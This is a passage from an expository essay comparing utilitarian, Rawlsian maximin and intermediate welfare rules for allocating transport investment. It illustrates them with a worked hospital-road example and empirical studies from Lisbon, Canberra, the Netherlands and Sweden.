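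Harsanyi replies that willingness to gamble reveals how much people care about the outcomes. On his view, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 does so because they attach unusual importance to having the larger sum. Greaves defends him on different grounds, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale for comparing the sizes of gains, so there was no independent scale for Harsanyi to have missed. On her account, the dispute is largely about the meaning of a word.

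Even if that is right, the theorem doesn't tell a planner how to weigh one person's gains against another's. Each person's utility scale comes from that person's own ranking, and the rankings don't determine how many of East's units equal one of West's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established only a weighted sum of well-being. Equal weights require a further premise, such as anonymity, and some way of comparing gains between people. An agency that values a minute equally for everybody has supplied both the premise and the comparison itself.

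### Rawls's difference principle

John Rawls also places people behind a veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but they do not assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. He argues that they would adopt the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only when these work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This principle ranks below two others that guarantee equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

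Rawls argues in part that nobody earns their natural talents. He therefore treats the distribution of talent as a common asset and holds that talent itself gives no one a claim to a larger share. This makes equality the starting point, and any departure from it must benefit the people with least.

The rest of the case concerns the choice behind the veil, where people have no evidence about how likely they are to occupy each position and are deciding the quality of an entire life. They must also be able to keep their agreement once they learn who they are. Residents of a remote district who had agreed to maximise total welfare might discover that they would go without a road indefinitely, because others would always gain more from the money. Rawls thinks people should not agree to principles they could not live with in the worst position.

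Harsanyi uses the same argument against the difference principle. Under that principle, he says, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that their ancestors had given that person undue priority. A city that lost a hospital so that one hamlet could have a slightly better road would have such a complaint.

Rawls also appeals to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi doubts that the principle applies, arguing that using someone as a means involves using their body or abilities, or at a stretch their property, for others' benefit. A city that flooded a village to make a reservoir might be doing that. A government that spent its road budget elsewhere would only be refusing the village something it had no prior right to. Arrow adds that the difference principle puts the talents of the able at the service of others, which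 looks just as much like using people as means.

As Arrow points out, Rawls's principles apply to the choice of social institutions and not separately to each allocation that society makes, so Rawls did not intend them as a formula for choosing projects. They also compare people by primary goods such as income and wealth. A village 90 minutes from a hospital may have the worst journey in the region, but if most of its residents are prosperous retired people, they are not the least advantaged in Rawls's sense, and the difference principle does not directly support project C. A planner who applies maximin to travel times is adapting Rawls, as many transport scholars have done, and needs a further argument that travel time is what should be shared fairly.

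Primary goods are also hard to measure. Arrow gives the example of a person with haemophilia who needs treatment costing about $4,000 a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. Equal income would not make that person equally well off. But if health is added to the list of primary goods, someone has to decide how much income a given loss of health is worth. A transport authority faces the same problem when it compares a district with low incomes to one with poor access to hospitals.

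### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In his 1975 paper, Harsanyi first criticizes maximin as a guide to personal decisions. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The flight carries a tiny risk of death, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is worse than the worst outcome of staying. Maximin therefore selects the dull job, however small the risk. Harsanyi says that a person who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street.

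He then gives two examples about justice. In the first, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In the second, society can spend a surplus on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or on training that would bring a trivial improvement to a person with a severe intellectual disability. The principle again requires choosing the smaller benefit.

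A health authority might have to choose between two towns for its only new clinic. The clinic would cure hundreds of people of a treatable disease in one town, or slightly relieve symptoms in the other, where people are sicker. Under maximin, the clinic would go to the sicker town.

Harsanyi quotes Rawls's response in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". According to Rawls, it was never meant to govern how a doctor treats patients or a university treats its students. Harsanyi calls this "a singularly inept defense" and argues that his examples work equally well if a whole country must divide its medical staff between the patients who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill. He asks how many people it would take for one set of moral principles to give way to another.

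Harsanyi's reply is effective if "macro" refers to the number of people involved. It is weaker if the word refers to the kind of decision, since even a national plan for medical staff is an allocation made within society's institutions. But the second reading does little to help a planner who wants to use maximin. The counterexamples apply to infrastructure budgets if the difference principle covers them, and if it does not, the planner cannot cite Rawls in support of building the village road.

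### Maximin as extreme caution

Arrow also offers a medical counterexample to maximin. Some procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that would reduce everyone else to poverty, and maximin would apparently require society to provide them. According to Arrow, Rawls answers that such cases will not occur in practice because societies are "close-knit", meaning that when the better-off gain, the worst-off gain as well. A transit agency would be close-knit in this sense if every profitable city line paid for better village buses.

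Arrow finds the assumption that everyone's welfare rises together implausible, since a government can easily cut taxes for the rich and welfare payments for the poor at the same time. He also notes that if the assumption held, maximin and the utilitarian sum would select the same policies, leaving no dispute between the two rules.

His main contribution is to show that maximin is a limiting case of Harsanyi's own argument. Let Uᵢ be a positive number for how well off person i is. People who agree on the order of outcomes can still differ in their willingness to take risks, and Arrow represents the different attitudes with the utility function −U⁻ᵃ, where a larger value of a means greater aversion to risk. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone then ranks options by

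W = (ΣUᵢ⁻ᵃ)^(−1/a),

and as a grows without limit, W approaches the smallest Uᵢ. Maximin is therefore the choice of someone behind Harsanyi's veil who is infinitely averse to risk.

The hospital example shows how cautious a person would have to be to choose the same project as maximin. Let U be 1 divided by the journey time, so that the person minimises the sum of the journey times, each raised to the power a. At a = 1 this is total travel time, and the person chooses project A. At a = 2 or a = 3 they choose B, the suburb's road. By a = 4 they choose C, as maximin does. The person therefore doesn't need infinite caution to favour the village in this case, but would need it to favour the village however few people live there and however little they gain.

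Rawls denies that his argument depends on anyone's attitude to risk. In his 1974 paper he calls maximin as a criterion of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and offers reasons for the first that are meant to be independent of the second. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that Rawls later said he had not derived the difference principle from the maximin rule of choice, and admitted that he had helped create this misconception.

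Harsanyi rejects the idea that people behind the veil could do without probabilities. When someone chooses between receiving $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows which result they consider at least as likely. Likewise, a person who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were almost certain. In the hospital example, this means treating a 1 per cent chance of living in the village as a near certainty.

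Daskal traces the fundamental disagreement to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Roughly, continuity means that a person who prefers one outcome to a second, and the second to a third, would accept some small enough risk of the third to get the first instead of the second. A follower of Rawls can hold that no gain in income justifies even a tiny risk of losing one's basic liberties. Daskal argues that rejecting continuity might support part of Rawls's principle of liberty but does not support the difference principle. For roads, his conclusion seems right, since most people would accept some very small chance of a 90-minute journey in return for a much better chance of a short one. Refusing every such risk is easier to understand when the bad outcome is having no safe water or emergency care.

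### Conditions that lead to leximin

Other arguments start from conditions on the ranking itself and show which rules satisfy them. The central results are in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977), which assumes strong Pareto, anonymity and independence. Independence requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities under those two options.

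Adding a condition known as Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond, leaves only leximin. Suppose everyone except persons i and j is equally well off under x and y. The condition is that

if yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ, then x is better than y.

Person i is worse off than person j under both options. If i prefers x and j prefers the other option, the condition resolves the conflict in i's favour, regardless of how much i gains or j loses.

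Hammond equity compares only two people, but applying it repeatedly can override the interests of any number. In the hospital example, a villager travels 90 minutes and a suburban resident 30 under project B, while under project C they travel 60 and 50. Starting from B, we can shorten one villager's journey from 90 minutes to 60 in nine equal steps, each of which lengthens a different suburban resident's journey from 30 minutes to 50. The villager has the longer journey throughout, so every step is an improvement under Hammond equity. Doing the same for all 100 villagers affects all 900 suburban residents and results in project C. A planner who accepts the condition for every pair must therefore prefer C, although B saves six times as many person-minutes.

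Hammond equity is a strong assumption, since it already gives the worse-off person absolute priority within each pair. D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin from conditions that look milder. One is separability, which requires that people who are equally well off under every option not influence the ranking. A planner comparing projects B and C could therefore ignore the city, whose journey is 20 minutes under both. Another is that the ranking must stay the same under any change that preserves the order of everyone's welfare levels, as the maximin ranking did when the planner took the square root of every figure.

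Together with strong Pareto, anonymity and independence, these conditions leave only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which here means absolute priority for the best-off. The researchers rule out leximax directly with a "minimal equity" condition.

### Conditions that lead to the sum

The utilitarian sum follows if the planner can compare gains in utility between people but not levels of utility. Formally, the ranking must stay the same when each person's utility uᵢ becomes αᵢ + βuᵢ, where β is positive and the same for everyone and αᵢ may differ between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that only the sum satisfies this condition along with strong Pareto, anonymity and independence.

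For example, suppose one bus route would give two villages utilities of (3, 5) and another would give them (4, 4). The condition permits subtracting 3 from the first village's utilities and 4 from the second's, which turns the comparison into (0, 1) against (1, 0). Anonymity makes those equally good, so (3, 5) and (4, 4) must be equally good too. The same reasoning applies to moving any amount of utility between any two people, so any two options with the same sum are equally good. If one option has a larger sum, strong Pareto makes it better.

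In d'Aspremont and Gevers's comparison, the sum and leximin differ only in the information about utilities that the planner may use, but the choice between them is not a technical matter. As they acknowledge, the condition that leads to the sum already makes it indifferent to the distribution of utility, because a planner who is not allowed to compare utility levels cannot favour the worst-off. Arrow sees an advantage in maximin because it needs only a ranking of who is better off than whom. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that this saving in information is illusory once a planner can compare people at all.

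### When the planner can compare both gains and levels

A planner with a table of journey times can compare both levels and differences of utility. In *Leximin and utilitarian rules* (1978), Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers ask which rules remain in that case. They require the ranking to stay the same only when everyone's utility changes from uᵢ to α + βuᵢ, with the same α and the same positive β for all. This demand is weaker than either of the earlier ones, so one might expect it to allow many more rules.

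As Sakamoto (2024) summarises in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, a ranking that satisfies this condition as well as strong Pareto, anonymity and separability must be leximin, leximax or "weak utilitarianism". Under weak utilitarianism, an option with a larger sum is always better, but the planner may use another criterion to break ties between equal sums. In the earlier example of two roads with equal totals, a weak utilitarian could choose the one with the shorter worst trip.

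Compromises between the sum of utilities and leximin fail because adding the same constant α to everyone's utility can change their rankings. For example, the sum of square roots ranks the utilities (4, 4), with a total of 4, above (0, 9), with a total of 3. Adding 100 to every utility reverses the ranking, because the totals become about 20.40 and 20.44. Adding the same amount to everyone doesn't affect the ranking by the sum of utilities, which depends on people's gains and losses, or by leximin, which depends on the order of utility levels.

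The theorem is therefore less restrictive for a planner whose measure has a meaningful zero, as journey time does. Such a planner can take distance from zero into account and use a rule between the sum and leximin. However, the choice of project can then depend on what counts as part of the journey. With a = 2 in Arrow's formula, project B wins, but A would win if the planner added a 30-minute wait at the hospital to everyone's journey. Weakening separability also allows compromises. Sakamoto weakens it by applying it to people's ranks, and the resulting class includes rules that weight each person by their position from worst-off to best-off.

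A planner needs a further principle to choose between the rules that survive the theorem. In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin compares the sum and leximin when both gains and levels are comparable, and finds that only the sum satisfies continuity and only leximin satisfies equity. Here continuity means that very small changes in utilities cannot abruptly reverse a ranking. To see how leximin violates it, suppose one plan leaves a village 60 minutes from a hospital and everyone else 50 minutes away, while another leaves the village slightly more than 60 minutes away and everyone else only 10. Leximin selects the first plan even if the village's extra time is a hundredth of a second, but switches to the second when the extra time is zero.

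### The dilemma of aggregation

The disagreement underlying the formal conditions is whether many small gains can outweigh one large loss. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon describes a man trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers cannot free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should act at once, however many people are watching. Under the utilitarian rule, they should wait if the audience is large enough, because the viewers' small losses would add up to more than the man's pain.

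Maximin avoids that conclusion but leads to the opposite one, in which a tiny gain to the worst-off person outweighs large losses to everyone else. A natural hope is to reject both extremes. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden show how difficult this is in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, restates their conditions, which in simplified form are:

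- Minimal non-aggregation: a large enough gain to one very badly off person outweighs a small enough loss to each of any number of well-off people.
- Minimal aggregation: for at least one size of population, a small loss to one person does not outweigh larger gains to everyone else.
- Replication invariance: if a region prefers one plan to another, so does a region made up of several identical copies of it.

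No consistent ranking satisfies all three together with weak Pareto and the weak Pigou–Dalton principle.

A rail timetable can illustrate the proof. In a community of ten people, one villager has a utility of 20 and nine city residents have 80 each. A faster timetable that skips some village stops would give the villager 19 and the city residents 82 each. Suppose this change counts as an improvement under minimal aggregation. By replication invariance, it is also an improvement in a region of 300 such communities, with 300 villagers and 2,700 city residents.

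Now suppose that a gain of 10 to one villager outweighs a loss of 0.1 to every city resident. The region slows the trains slightly to provide such a gain, then spreads it equally among the 300 villagers, which is never a change for the worse under Pigou–Dalton. After 21 rounds, each villager has gained 0.7 and each city resident has lost 2.1, leaving villagers at 19.7 and city residents at 79.9. Every step was acceptable, yet everyone is worse off than before the timetable changed, so the result is worse under weak Pareto.

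Fleurbaey and Tungodden show that a planner who keeps non-aggregation and the other conditions must follow maximin wherever maximin gives a strict ranking. Non-aggregation by itself protects only large gains to the very badly off, but combined with the other conditions it gives absolute priority to any gain to the worst-off. A planner who finds this unacceptable can give up non-aggregation and allow enough small gains in the city to outweigh a grave loss in the village.

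A third possibility is to give up replication invariance. Sakamoto shows that the result depends on the form of aggregation. The quantitative form requires accepting a small loss to one person once some fixed number of people, say 10,000, would each gain enough. He proves that this conflicts with minimal non-aggregation and weak Pareto even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton. The ratio form accepts the loss only when a sufficiently large share of the population would gain, and it is compatible with minimal non-aggregation, strong Pareto and anonymity. Sakamoto cites several economic experiments as support for balancing majority and minority interests this way.

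Under the ratio form, a transport authority's decision to close a village station would depend on the proportion of residents who benefit, not just the number. Administrative boundaries could also affect the decision. Two identical counties might each be right to make a timetable change, but if they merged, the single authority might be right to reject the same change in both.

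## The case for each rule in transport planning

The theorems behind the sum and leximin take everyone's utility as given, but a transport planner has to choose a measure of utility before applying either rule. Transport scholars disagree about which measure to use. The main candidates are the minutes a project saves, the money travellers would pay for those minutes, and accessibility.

### Time savings and willingness to pay

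Most Western governments assess large transport projects with cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's benefits and costs in monetary terms. *An empirical assessment of Dutch citizens' preferences for spatial equality* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, 2017) cites an estimate that time savings make up around 80 per cent of the benefits. Economists convert these savings into money using a value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. They often estimate it by asking people to choose between faster, more expensive journeys and slower, cheaper ones.

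Richer people will usually pay more for a faster journey because they have more to spend. Suppose a council can build one of two roads, each of which would save every user ten minutes a day. The north road would have 1,000 users who would each pay £18 to save an hour. The south road would have 1,500 poorer users who would each pay £9. Ten minutes is then worth £3 to each northern user and £1.50 to each southern one, so the north has a two-to-one advantage per user.

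| Road | Users | Daily benefit at users' own values | Daily benefit at £12.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | £3,000 | £2,100 |
| South | 1,500 | £2,250 | £3,150 |

The last column applies one standard value of time to everybody, here the average across all 2,500 users. Ten minutes is worth £2.10 whoever saves it, and the south road ranks higher. The standard value multiplies northern benefits by 0.7 and southern benefits by 1.4, so it has the same effect as giving extra weight to poorer travellers. It also ranks the roads by person-minutes, as the utilitarian rule did in the hospital example.

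Adding up willingness to pay is the same as adding up utility only if a pound is worth the same to everyone. If a pound gives a southern user twice as much utility as it gives a northern user, £1.50 in the south and £3 in the north are equal gains, and the utilitarian rule favours the south road.

A standard value can also lead a council to build things that poorer people would not choose to buy. Suppose the south road costs the equivalent of £1.80 per user per day. It passes the test because the standard value of the saving is £2.10, but the users value the saving at only £1.50 and would rather have the £1.80. This is a good objection to the road if the council could and would give them the money instead.

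Neither way of pricing time does much to help people who rarely travel. Lucas, van Wee and Maat (2015), in *A method to evaluate equitable accessibility*, point out that socially excluded people are seldom willing or able to pay the full cost of a new service, so willingness to pay is a poor test of services meant for them. Nahmias-Biran, Martens and Shiftan (2017), in *Integrating equity in transportation project assessment*, make a similar criticism of planning around forecast demand. Demand depends on what people can afford as well as what they want, so a network planned around it is likely to reproduce the distribution of income.

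### Measuring accessibility

Many scholars argue that planners should look at accessibility, meaning the places people can reach. *Justice in transport as justice in accessibility* (Martens, 2012) distinguishes this from potential mobility, the ease with which a person can move through space. A driver on empty roads in a region with no hospital has plenty of potential mobility but poor access to health care. Opening a clinic there would improve access without making any road faster, so an analysis of travel speeds would miss the benefit.

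A common way to calculate the accessibility of place i is

Aᵢ = Σⱼ Oⱼ f(Tᵢⱼ),

where Oⱼ is the number of jobs or other opportunities at place j, Tᵢⱼ is the travel time from i to j, and f reduces the value of distant opportunities. In a cumulative measure, f is 1 up to a time limit and 0 beyond it, so Aᵢ is simply the number of opportunities within the limit. In a gravity measure, f falls gradually, often as e^(−bT). De Menezes Amorim and de Abreu e Silva (2024), in *Comparing the application of different justice theories in equity analysis*, set b at 0.056 for Lisbon, with time in minutes. A job 10 minutes away then counts as 0.57 of a job, one 30 minutes away as 0.19, and one an hour away as 0.03.

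A cumulative measure is easier to explain, but the time limit can decide which project wins. In the hospital example, a limit of 30 minutes favours project B, which cuts the suburb's journey from 50 minutes to 30. The city was already within the limit, and the village stays outside it. With a limit of 60 minutes, the city and the suburb are both already within the limit, so only project C, which cuts the village's journey from 90 minutes to 60, has any effect. The utilitarian rule and maximin then both select C, so changing the limit removes their disagreement.

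Access also varies between people in the same place. Lucas and colleagues list the factors researchers try to capture: where destinations are, what transport is available, when services run, and what each person needs, can afford and is physically able to use. They add confidence and knowledge of the transport system, which matter for people with poor literacy or mental disabilities. Few accessibility models include all of these factors. *Economic Perspectives on Transport and Equality* (Lewis, 2011) quotes a 2003 British study in which 31 per cent of people without a car had difficulty travelling to their local hospital, compared with 17 per cent of people with one.

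### The case for helping people with poor access

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute distinguishes horizontal from vertical equity. Horizontal equity means treating people with similar needs and abilities alike, for example by spending the same on each person or charging drivers for the costs they impose on others. Vertical equity means favouring disadvantaged people, such as those who have low incomes or who find travel difficult because they have a disability or no car.

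Horizontal equity does little for remote places if it means equal spending per person. Suppose the council in the hospital example divides a £9 million budget equally among the region's 10,000 people. Each person's share is £900, and the village's is £90,000, a hundredth of the cost of its road. The case for the village has to come from vertical equity, which raises the question of why transport should favour the disadvantaged when most goods go to whoever can pay.

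Martens draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which argues that the fair way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the society that shares it. The market can distribute necklaces and mobile phones, but Western societies think money should not determine who gets health care or education. Each of these goods belongs in its own "sphere", with its own principle of distribution. Martens argues that accessibility also deserves a separate sphere. He is concerned with accessibility as a whole rather than equal shares of bus subsidies or road space, much as education policy is more about schooling than about who has which textbook.

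Nahmias-Biran and colleagues accept this as a criticism of planning around demand but observe that it does not specify how to distribute accessibility instead. Walzer would base the distribution on a society's shared understandings, which may be unclear or reflect the interests of dominant groups. In his later book *Transport Justice*, Martens argues that everyone should have a sufficient level of accessibility in most circumstances. According to de Menezes Amorim and de Abreu e Silva, Martens thinks philosophy cannot determine what level is sufficient and leaves the decision to democratic deliberation.

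Pereira, Schwanen and Banister (2017), in *Distributive justice and equity in transportation*, reach a similar conclusion by combining Rawls with the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which concerns what people can actually do with the resources they have. A bus stop outside the door does not give a wheelchair user access to a hospital if the bus has steps. Pereira and colleagues treat accessibility as a capability and propose minimum standards of access to key destinations. They take from Rawls respect for individual rights and priority for disadvantaged groups. They also argue that transport policy should reduce inequalities of opportunity and limit harm to third parties, such as pollution.

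Rawls's own theory may not cover accessibility. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues call the combination eclectic and compare it with attempts to extend Rawls to health care. Rawls suggested taxing better-off people to pay for care until further spending would leave the least advantaged worse off overall, for instance because high taxes had reduced everyone's income. Finding that point requires weighing health against income, which is the difficulty Arrow raised about primary goods. Adding accessibility creates the same difficulty. The researchers agree that policy should give priority to disadvantaged groups, but think this needs more justification than an appeal to Rawls.

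A minimum standard is also hard to define. Van Luven's (2022) master's thesis, *Evaluating and modifying a public transport network to achieve an equitable distribution*, used three principles to look for postcode zones south of Amsterdam that were underserved by public transport. The first was equal travel costs everywhere, the second was access in line with population and job density, and the third was that travel by public transport should cost no more than 211 per cent of the cost by car. No zone failed all three tests. The test based on car costs also flagged some zones with good public transport, because driving there was even easier. Most of the zones that failed at least one test were sparsely populated, and many were at the edge of the area, so the three principles identified roughly the same kind of place as underserved.

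### The case for building where benefits are largest

The opposing case starts from the idea that a larger total leaves more to share. *Between fairness, welfare and feasibility* illustrates the conflict with a railway between two cities. A fast line passes through a third city without stopping, leaving it with noise but no train service. A slower line stops in all three. The fast line has the greater total value, but the slow one spreads its value fairly evenly and is the maximin choice.

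Suppose the fast line is worth £10 million to each of the two end cities and costs the middle city £2 million, while the slow line is worth £5 million to each of the three. The total is £18 million for the fast line and £15 million for the slow one. If the end cities each pay the middle city £4 million, the fast line leaves every city with £6 million, which is £1 million more than it would get from the slow line.

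The economist Arnold Harberger applied this reasoning to public spending in general. According to Mouter and colleagues, he argued in 1978 that a government concerned about distribution should consider changing its taxes, because roads and parks redistribute less efficiently. In the Dutch case, Mouter and colleagues suggest, the government could lower taxes in regions that receive few transport benefits, or let each region raise and spend its own transport budget. The second option would help a poor region only if it had enough taxpayers to fund the projects it needed.

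Supporters of the sum can also point out that dense places contain many poor people. If 15 per cent of the 9,000 city residents in the hospital example are poor, they number 1,350, more than the combined population of the suburb and the village. Project A would save them 4,050 person-minutes, whereas project C would save the villagers only 3,000, even if all of them were poor. The argument is stronger for buses and trains than for roads. Lewis reports that, around 2000, 63 per cent of the poorest fifth of British households had no car.

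If the public always pays to connect remote homes, the people who build and buy them do not bear the full cost of their location, so more people may settle in places that are expensive to serve. A new road can also raise house prices and rents, so landlords may gain more than the tenants the planner meant to help. Martens acknowledges that people's responsibility for choosing where to live affects justice in transport, but leaves the matter open.

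Transport investment can also make workers more productive and raise incomes, which Lewis considers important for closing income gaps between regions. He wants governments to use transport to reduce inequality directly, rather than leave equality to the tax system.

### Why cash may not be enough

The redistribution argument depends on payments that governments seldom make. In the railway example, the fast line is better for everyone only after the end cities have paid £8 million between them. If they pay nothing, the middle city loses £2 million and the chance of a station. Payment is especially unlikely when the cities are in different countries or regions, since no single government can order the transfer. The middle city may then block the fast line, and a planner who ignored distribution could end up with no railway.

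Cash also cannot buy a service that does not exist. A villager who receives £200 a year can spend it on taxis or put it towards a car, but cannot run a bus route with it. A hundred villagers could run one together only if they agreed on a timetable and everyone contributed their share. Giving the money to the village council would solve that problem, but the council would then take over the planner's job of deciding what transport to provide. Cash is least useful to children and to people who cannot drive because of age or disability. It may work better than a road for some other residents, especially in a village so small that a subsidised taxi costs less than a bus.

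Moving away is not always possible either. Poor households may live at the edge of a city because they save more on rent than they spend on extra travel. Others care for relatives nearby, or own a house that would not sell for enough to buy one closer to work. The argument about costly settlement is more convincing for homes not yet built, because a government can make developers pay for the roads and pipes that new estates need without withdrawing services from people who have lived in a village for decades.

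### Poor places and poor people

Badly connected people are not necessarily poor, as the earlier example of a village of prosperous retirees showed, and a poor tenant in the city centre may live next to a station. Maximin would favour the village if applied to accessibility and the tenant if applied to income. Cash transfers based on income would help the tenant but not a villager with a good pension who can no longer drive.

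A model of bus services in southern Canberra illustrates how much the choice of rule can matter. In *Operationalizing Social Justice Theories in Transport Resource Allocation*, Qiu, Rey and Waller allocated a fixed fleet among routes and counted the jobs that residents of each area could reach within 75 minutes. When they maximised the total across all residents, people in the worst-connected area could reach 34,031 jobs. When they gave extra weight to areas with high unemployment, that figure fell to 26,653, and the average for the fifth of residents with the poorest access fell from 66,963 to 43,220. Both fell because the areas with the most unemployment were not the ones with the worst buses.

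The weights may still be right despite this result. If the aim is to reduce unemployment, an extra bus may be more useful in a suburb with many people looking for work and few vacancies nearby than in a badly connected suburb where most people have jobs. But a planner who wants to help poor people needs to know where they live and how they travel, which a map of journey times doesn't show.

### The Lisbon Metro under different theories of justice

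De Menezes Amorim and de Abreu e Silva tested one project, Lisbon's plan to turn its green metro line into a circle, against several theories. The plan would add two stations in the centre and take over part of the yellow line, leaving the yellow line with only seven stations, mostly in the north. They used a gravity measure to compare access to jobs, education, health care, shops and leisure before and after the change for about 334,000 people living within 400 metres of a station.

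Average accessibility rose by 3.3 per cent, and about 70 per cent of residents gained. Accessibility rose by 42 per cent around Estrela and 30 per cent around Santos, the two new stations, but fell in fifteen other station areas. The losses were tiny on the red line but exceeded 10 per cent at six stations on the shortened yellow line, reaching 17 per cent at Telheiras.

The researchers judged the project good on utilitarian grounds. They concluded that neither Rawls nor Walzer gives a definite enough rule for distributing accessibility, so they used a principle from Martens and two co-authors instead. This principle is to maximize average accessibility while limiting the gap between groups. Ideally the public would decide how large a gap to allow, but the researchers required only that the gap not grow. Because the Portuguese census does not record income, they defined the disadvantaged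 group as people with no more than elementary schooling.

The minimum for the capability approach was based on a travel time of 30 minutes, close to the average commute in Lisbon. A station area met it only if every other station area could be reached within that time.

| Measure | Before | After | Supports the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility, all residents | 15,835 | 16,359 | Yes |
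| Gap between all residents and the disadvantaged group | 422 | 461 | No |
| Residents below the minimum, 30-minute limit | 70% | 47% | Yes |
| Residents below the minimum, 40-minute limit | 15% | 34% | No |

The objection based on the gap is weak. The gap grew by 9 per cent, but as a share of average accessibility it rose only from 2.7 to 2.8 per cent. The disadvantaged group's own average rose from 15,413 to 15,898, so the line would satisfy maximin applied to the two groups. It might fail maximin applied to station areas, if one of the areas that lost access was already the worst connected.

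The minimum standard is more troubling because the verdict changes when the limit rises above 36 minutes. Someone who considers 30 minutes a reasonable maximum would approve the project but would have to reject it if the maximum were 40. The verdict probably changes because the new line shortens many moderate journeys but forces passengers from the north to change trains, which lengthens some journeys that were already long. The test is also strict for a basic minimum, since few people need to reach every part of a metro network.

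### What Dutch and Swedish citizens prefer

Politicians often care more about regional balance than about accessibility. In the Netherlands, about 80 per cent of infrastructure investment between 2010 and 2015 went to the Randstad, the urban region in the west. A member of parliament called this unfair because the rest of the country had 42 per cent of the population and earned 47 per cent of national income. This is an appeal to horizontal equity, on the grounds that people all over the country pay taxes and so should all get something back.

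Mouter and colleagues tested whether citizens agree. They divided the country into the Randstad (including the neighbouring province of Flevoland) and everywhere else. Each of 174 people made ten choices among three national investment plans that differed in total time saved and in how evenly the two regions shared the savings. One plan might save the average person 12 minutes in one region and 2 in the other, while another saved 7 and 5. Another 165 people made similar choices about plans to prevent traffic deaths.

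In the experiment on travel time, 48 per cent of participants named the distribution between regions as their most important criterion, 30 per cent named savings in the region where they travelled most, and 22 per cent named the national total. A statistical model that grouped participants by their choices placed 54 per cent in a group with a strong preference for equality. Members of this group would give up about 2.3 minutes of total savings to bring each region one minute closer to the average, although this estimate is imprecise.

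Participants cared more about the total when lives were at stake. In one typical choice about safety, most picked the plan that prevented the most deaths, and a third picked the most equal one. The researchers do not explain the difference. Perhaps people are willing to lose a few minutes for fairness between regions but are reluctant to let more people die for it.

Support for equality did not vary noticeably with income, political views or region, so it did not come only from people outside the Randstad wanting more money. Better-educated participants favoured equality more strongly. Mouter and colleagues suspect that some less-educated participants found the task difficult and used simpler rules, such as choosing the largest total. The province of Limburg, which lies outside the Randstad, paid for the research.

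Participants saw how much time each region would save but not how long its journeys already were, so they could not have identified the worst-off region. They were choosing equal shares of the gains, which is not evidence for maximin. Mouter and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with information about current travel times and tax payments, to learn whether people are responding to need or to the feeling that every region has paid for its share.

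*Public preferences for distribution in the context of transport investments* (2022), a Swedish experiment, reports fairly strong preferences for equality between regions, between income groups and especially between women and men. When benefits were unequal, people tended to prefer plans that favoured low earners, women and regions outside the big cities. This is closer to vertical equity, since a preference for equal shares alone would give no reason to favour one group over another.

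## Rules that lie between the two

Many planners will find that maximizing total welfare is too harsh on remote places and that maximin gives too little weight to how many people benefit. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules in between. Most require the planner to choose a number, such as an exponent, a weight or a minimum standard, and this choice often determines which project is selected.

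### The power-sum rule

The power-sum rule raises each person's cost to a power p before adding up the results. If nᵢ people in place i have a journey of tᵢ minutes, the planner minimises

Σnᵢtᵢᵖ.

At p = 1, this is total travel time. As p grows, the longest journeys account for a growing share of the total, and the rule approaches maximin. Arrow's formula for a cautious person behind the veil of ignorance has the same form, but p can just as well represent a planner's concern for people with long journeys.

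In the hospital example, p = 1 selects project A, the city's road. At p = 2, the calculation for project B gives 9,000 × 20² = 3,600,000 for the city, 900 × 30² = 810,000 for the suburb and 100 × 90² = 810,000 for the village. The table shows the same calculation for each project, in thousands for p = 2 and in millions for p = 4.

| Power | Project | City | Suburb | Village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
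| p = 2 | A | 2,601 | 2,250 | 810 | 5,661 |
| p = 2 | B | 3,600 | 810 | 810 | 5,220 |
| p = 2 | C | 3,600 | 2,250 | 360 | 6,210 |
| p = 4 | A | 752 | 5,625 | 6,561 | 12,938 |
| p = 4 | B | 1,440 | 729 | 6,561 | 8,730 |
| p = 4 | C | 1,440 | 5,625 | 1,296 | 8,361 |

B has the smallest total at p = 2 and p = 3, and C has the smallest at p = 4 and above. The choice moves from the city to the suburb at about p = 1.5, and from the suburb to the village at about p = 3.9.

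The exponent p determines how much more a minute saved counts on a long journey than on a short one. The value of a small saving on a journey of t minutes is proportional to tᵖ⁻¹, so at p = 2 a minute off a 90-minute journey counts 4.5 times as much as a minute off a 20-minute one. At p = 4 it counts about 91 times as much.

The number of people in each place still matters, however. Even at p = 4, C beats B only if the village has at least 93 people. And if the city had 69,000 residents instead of 9,000, three minutes off their journeys would outweigh half an hour off the villagers'.

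### Prioritarianism

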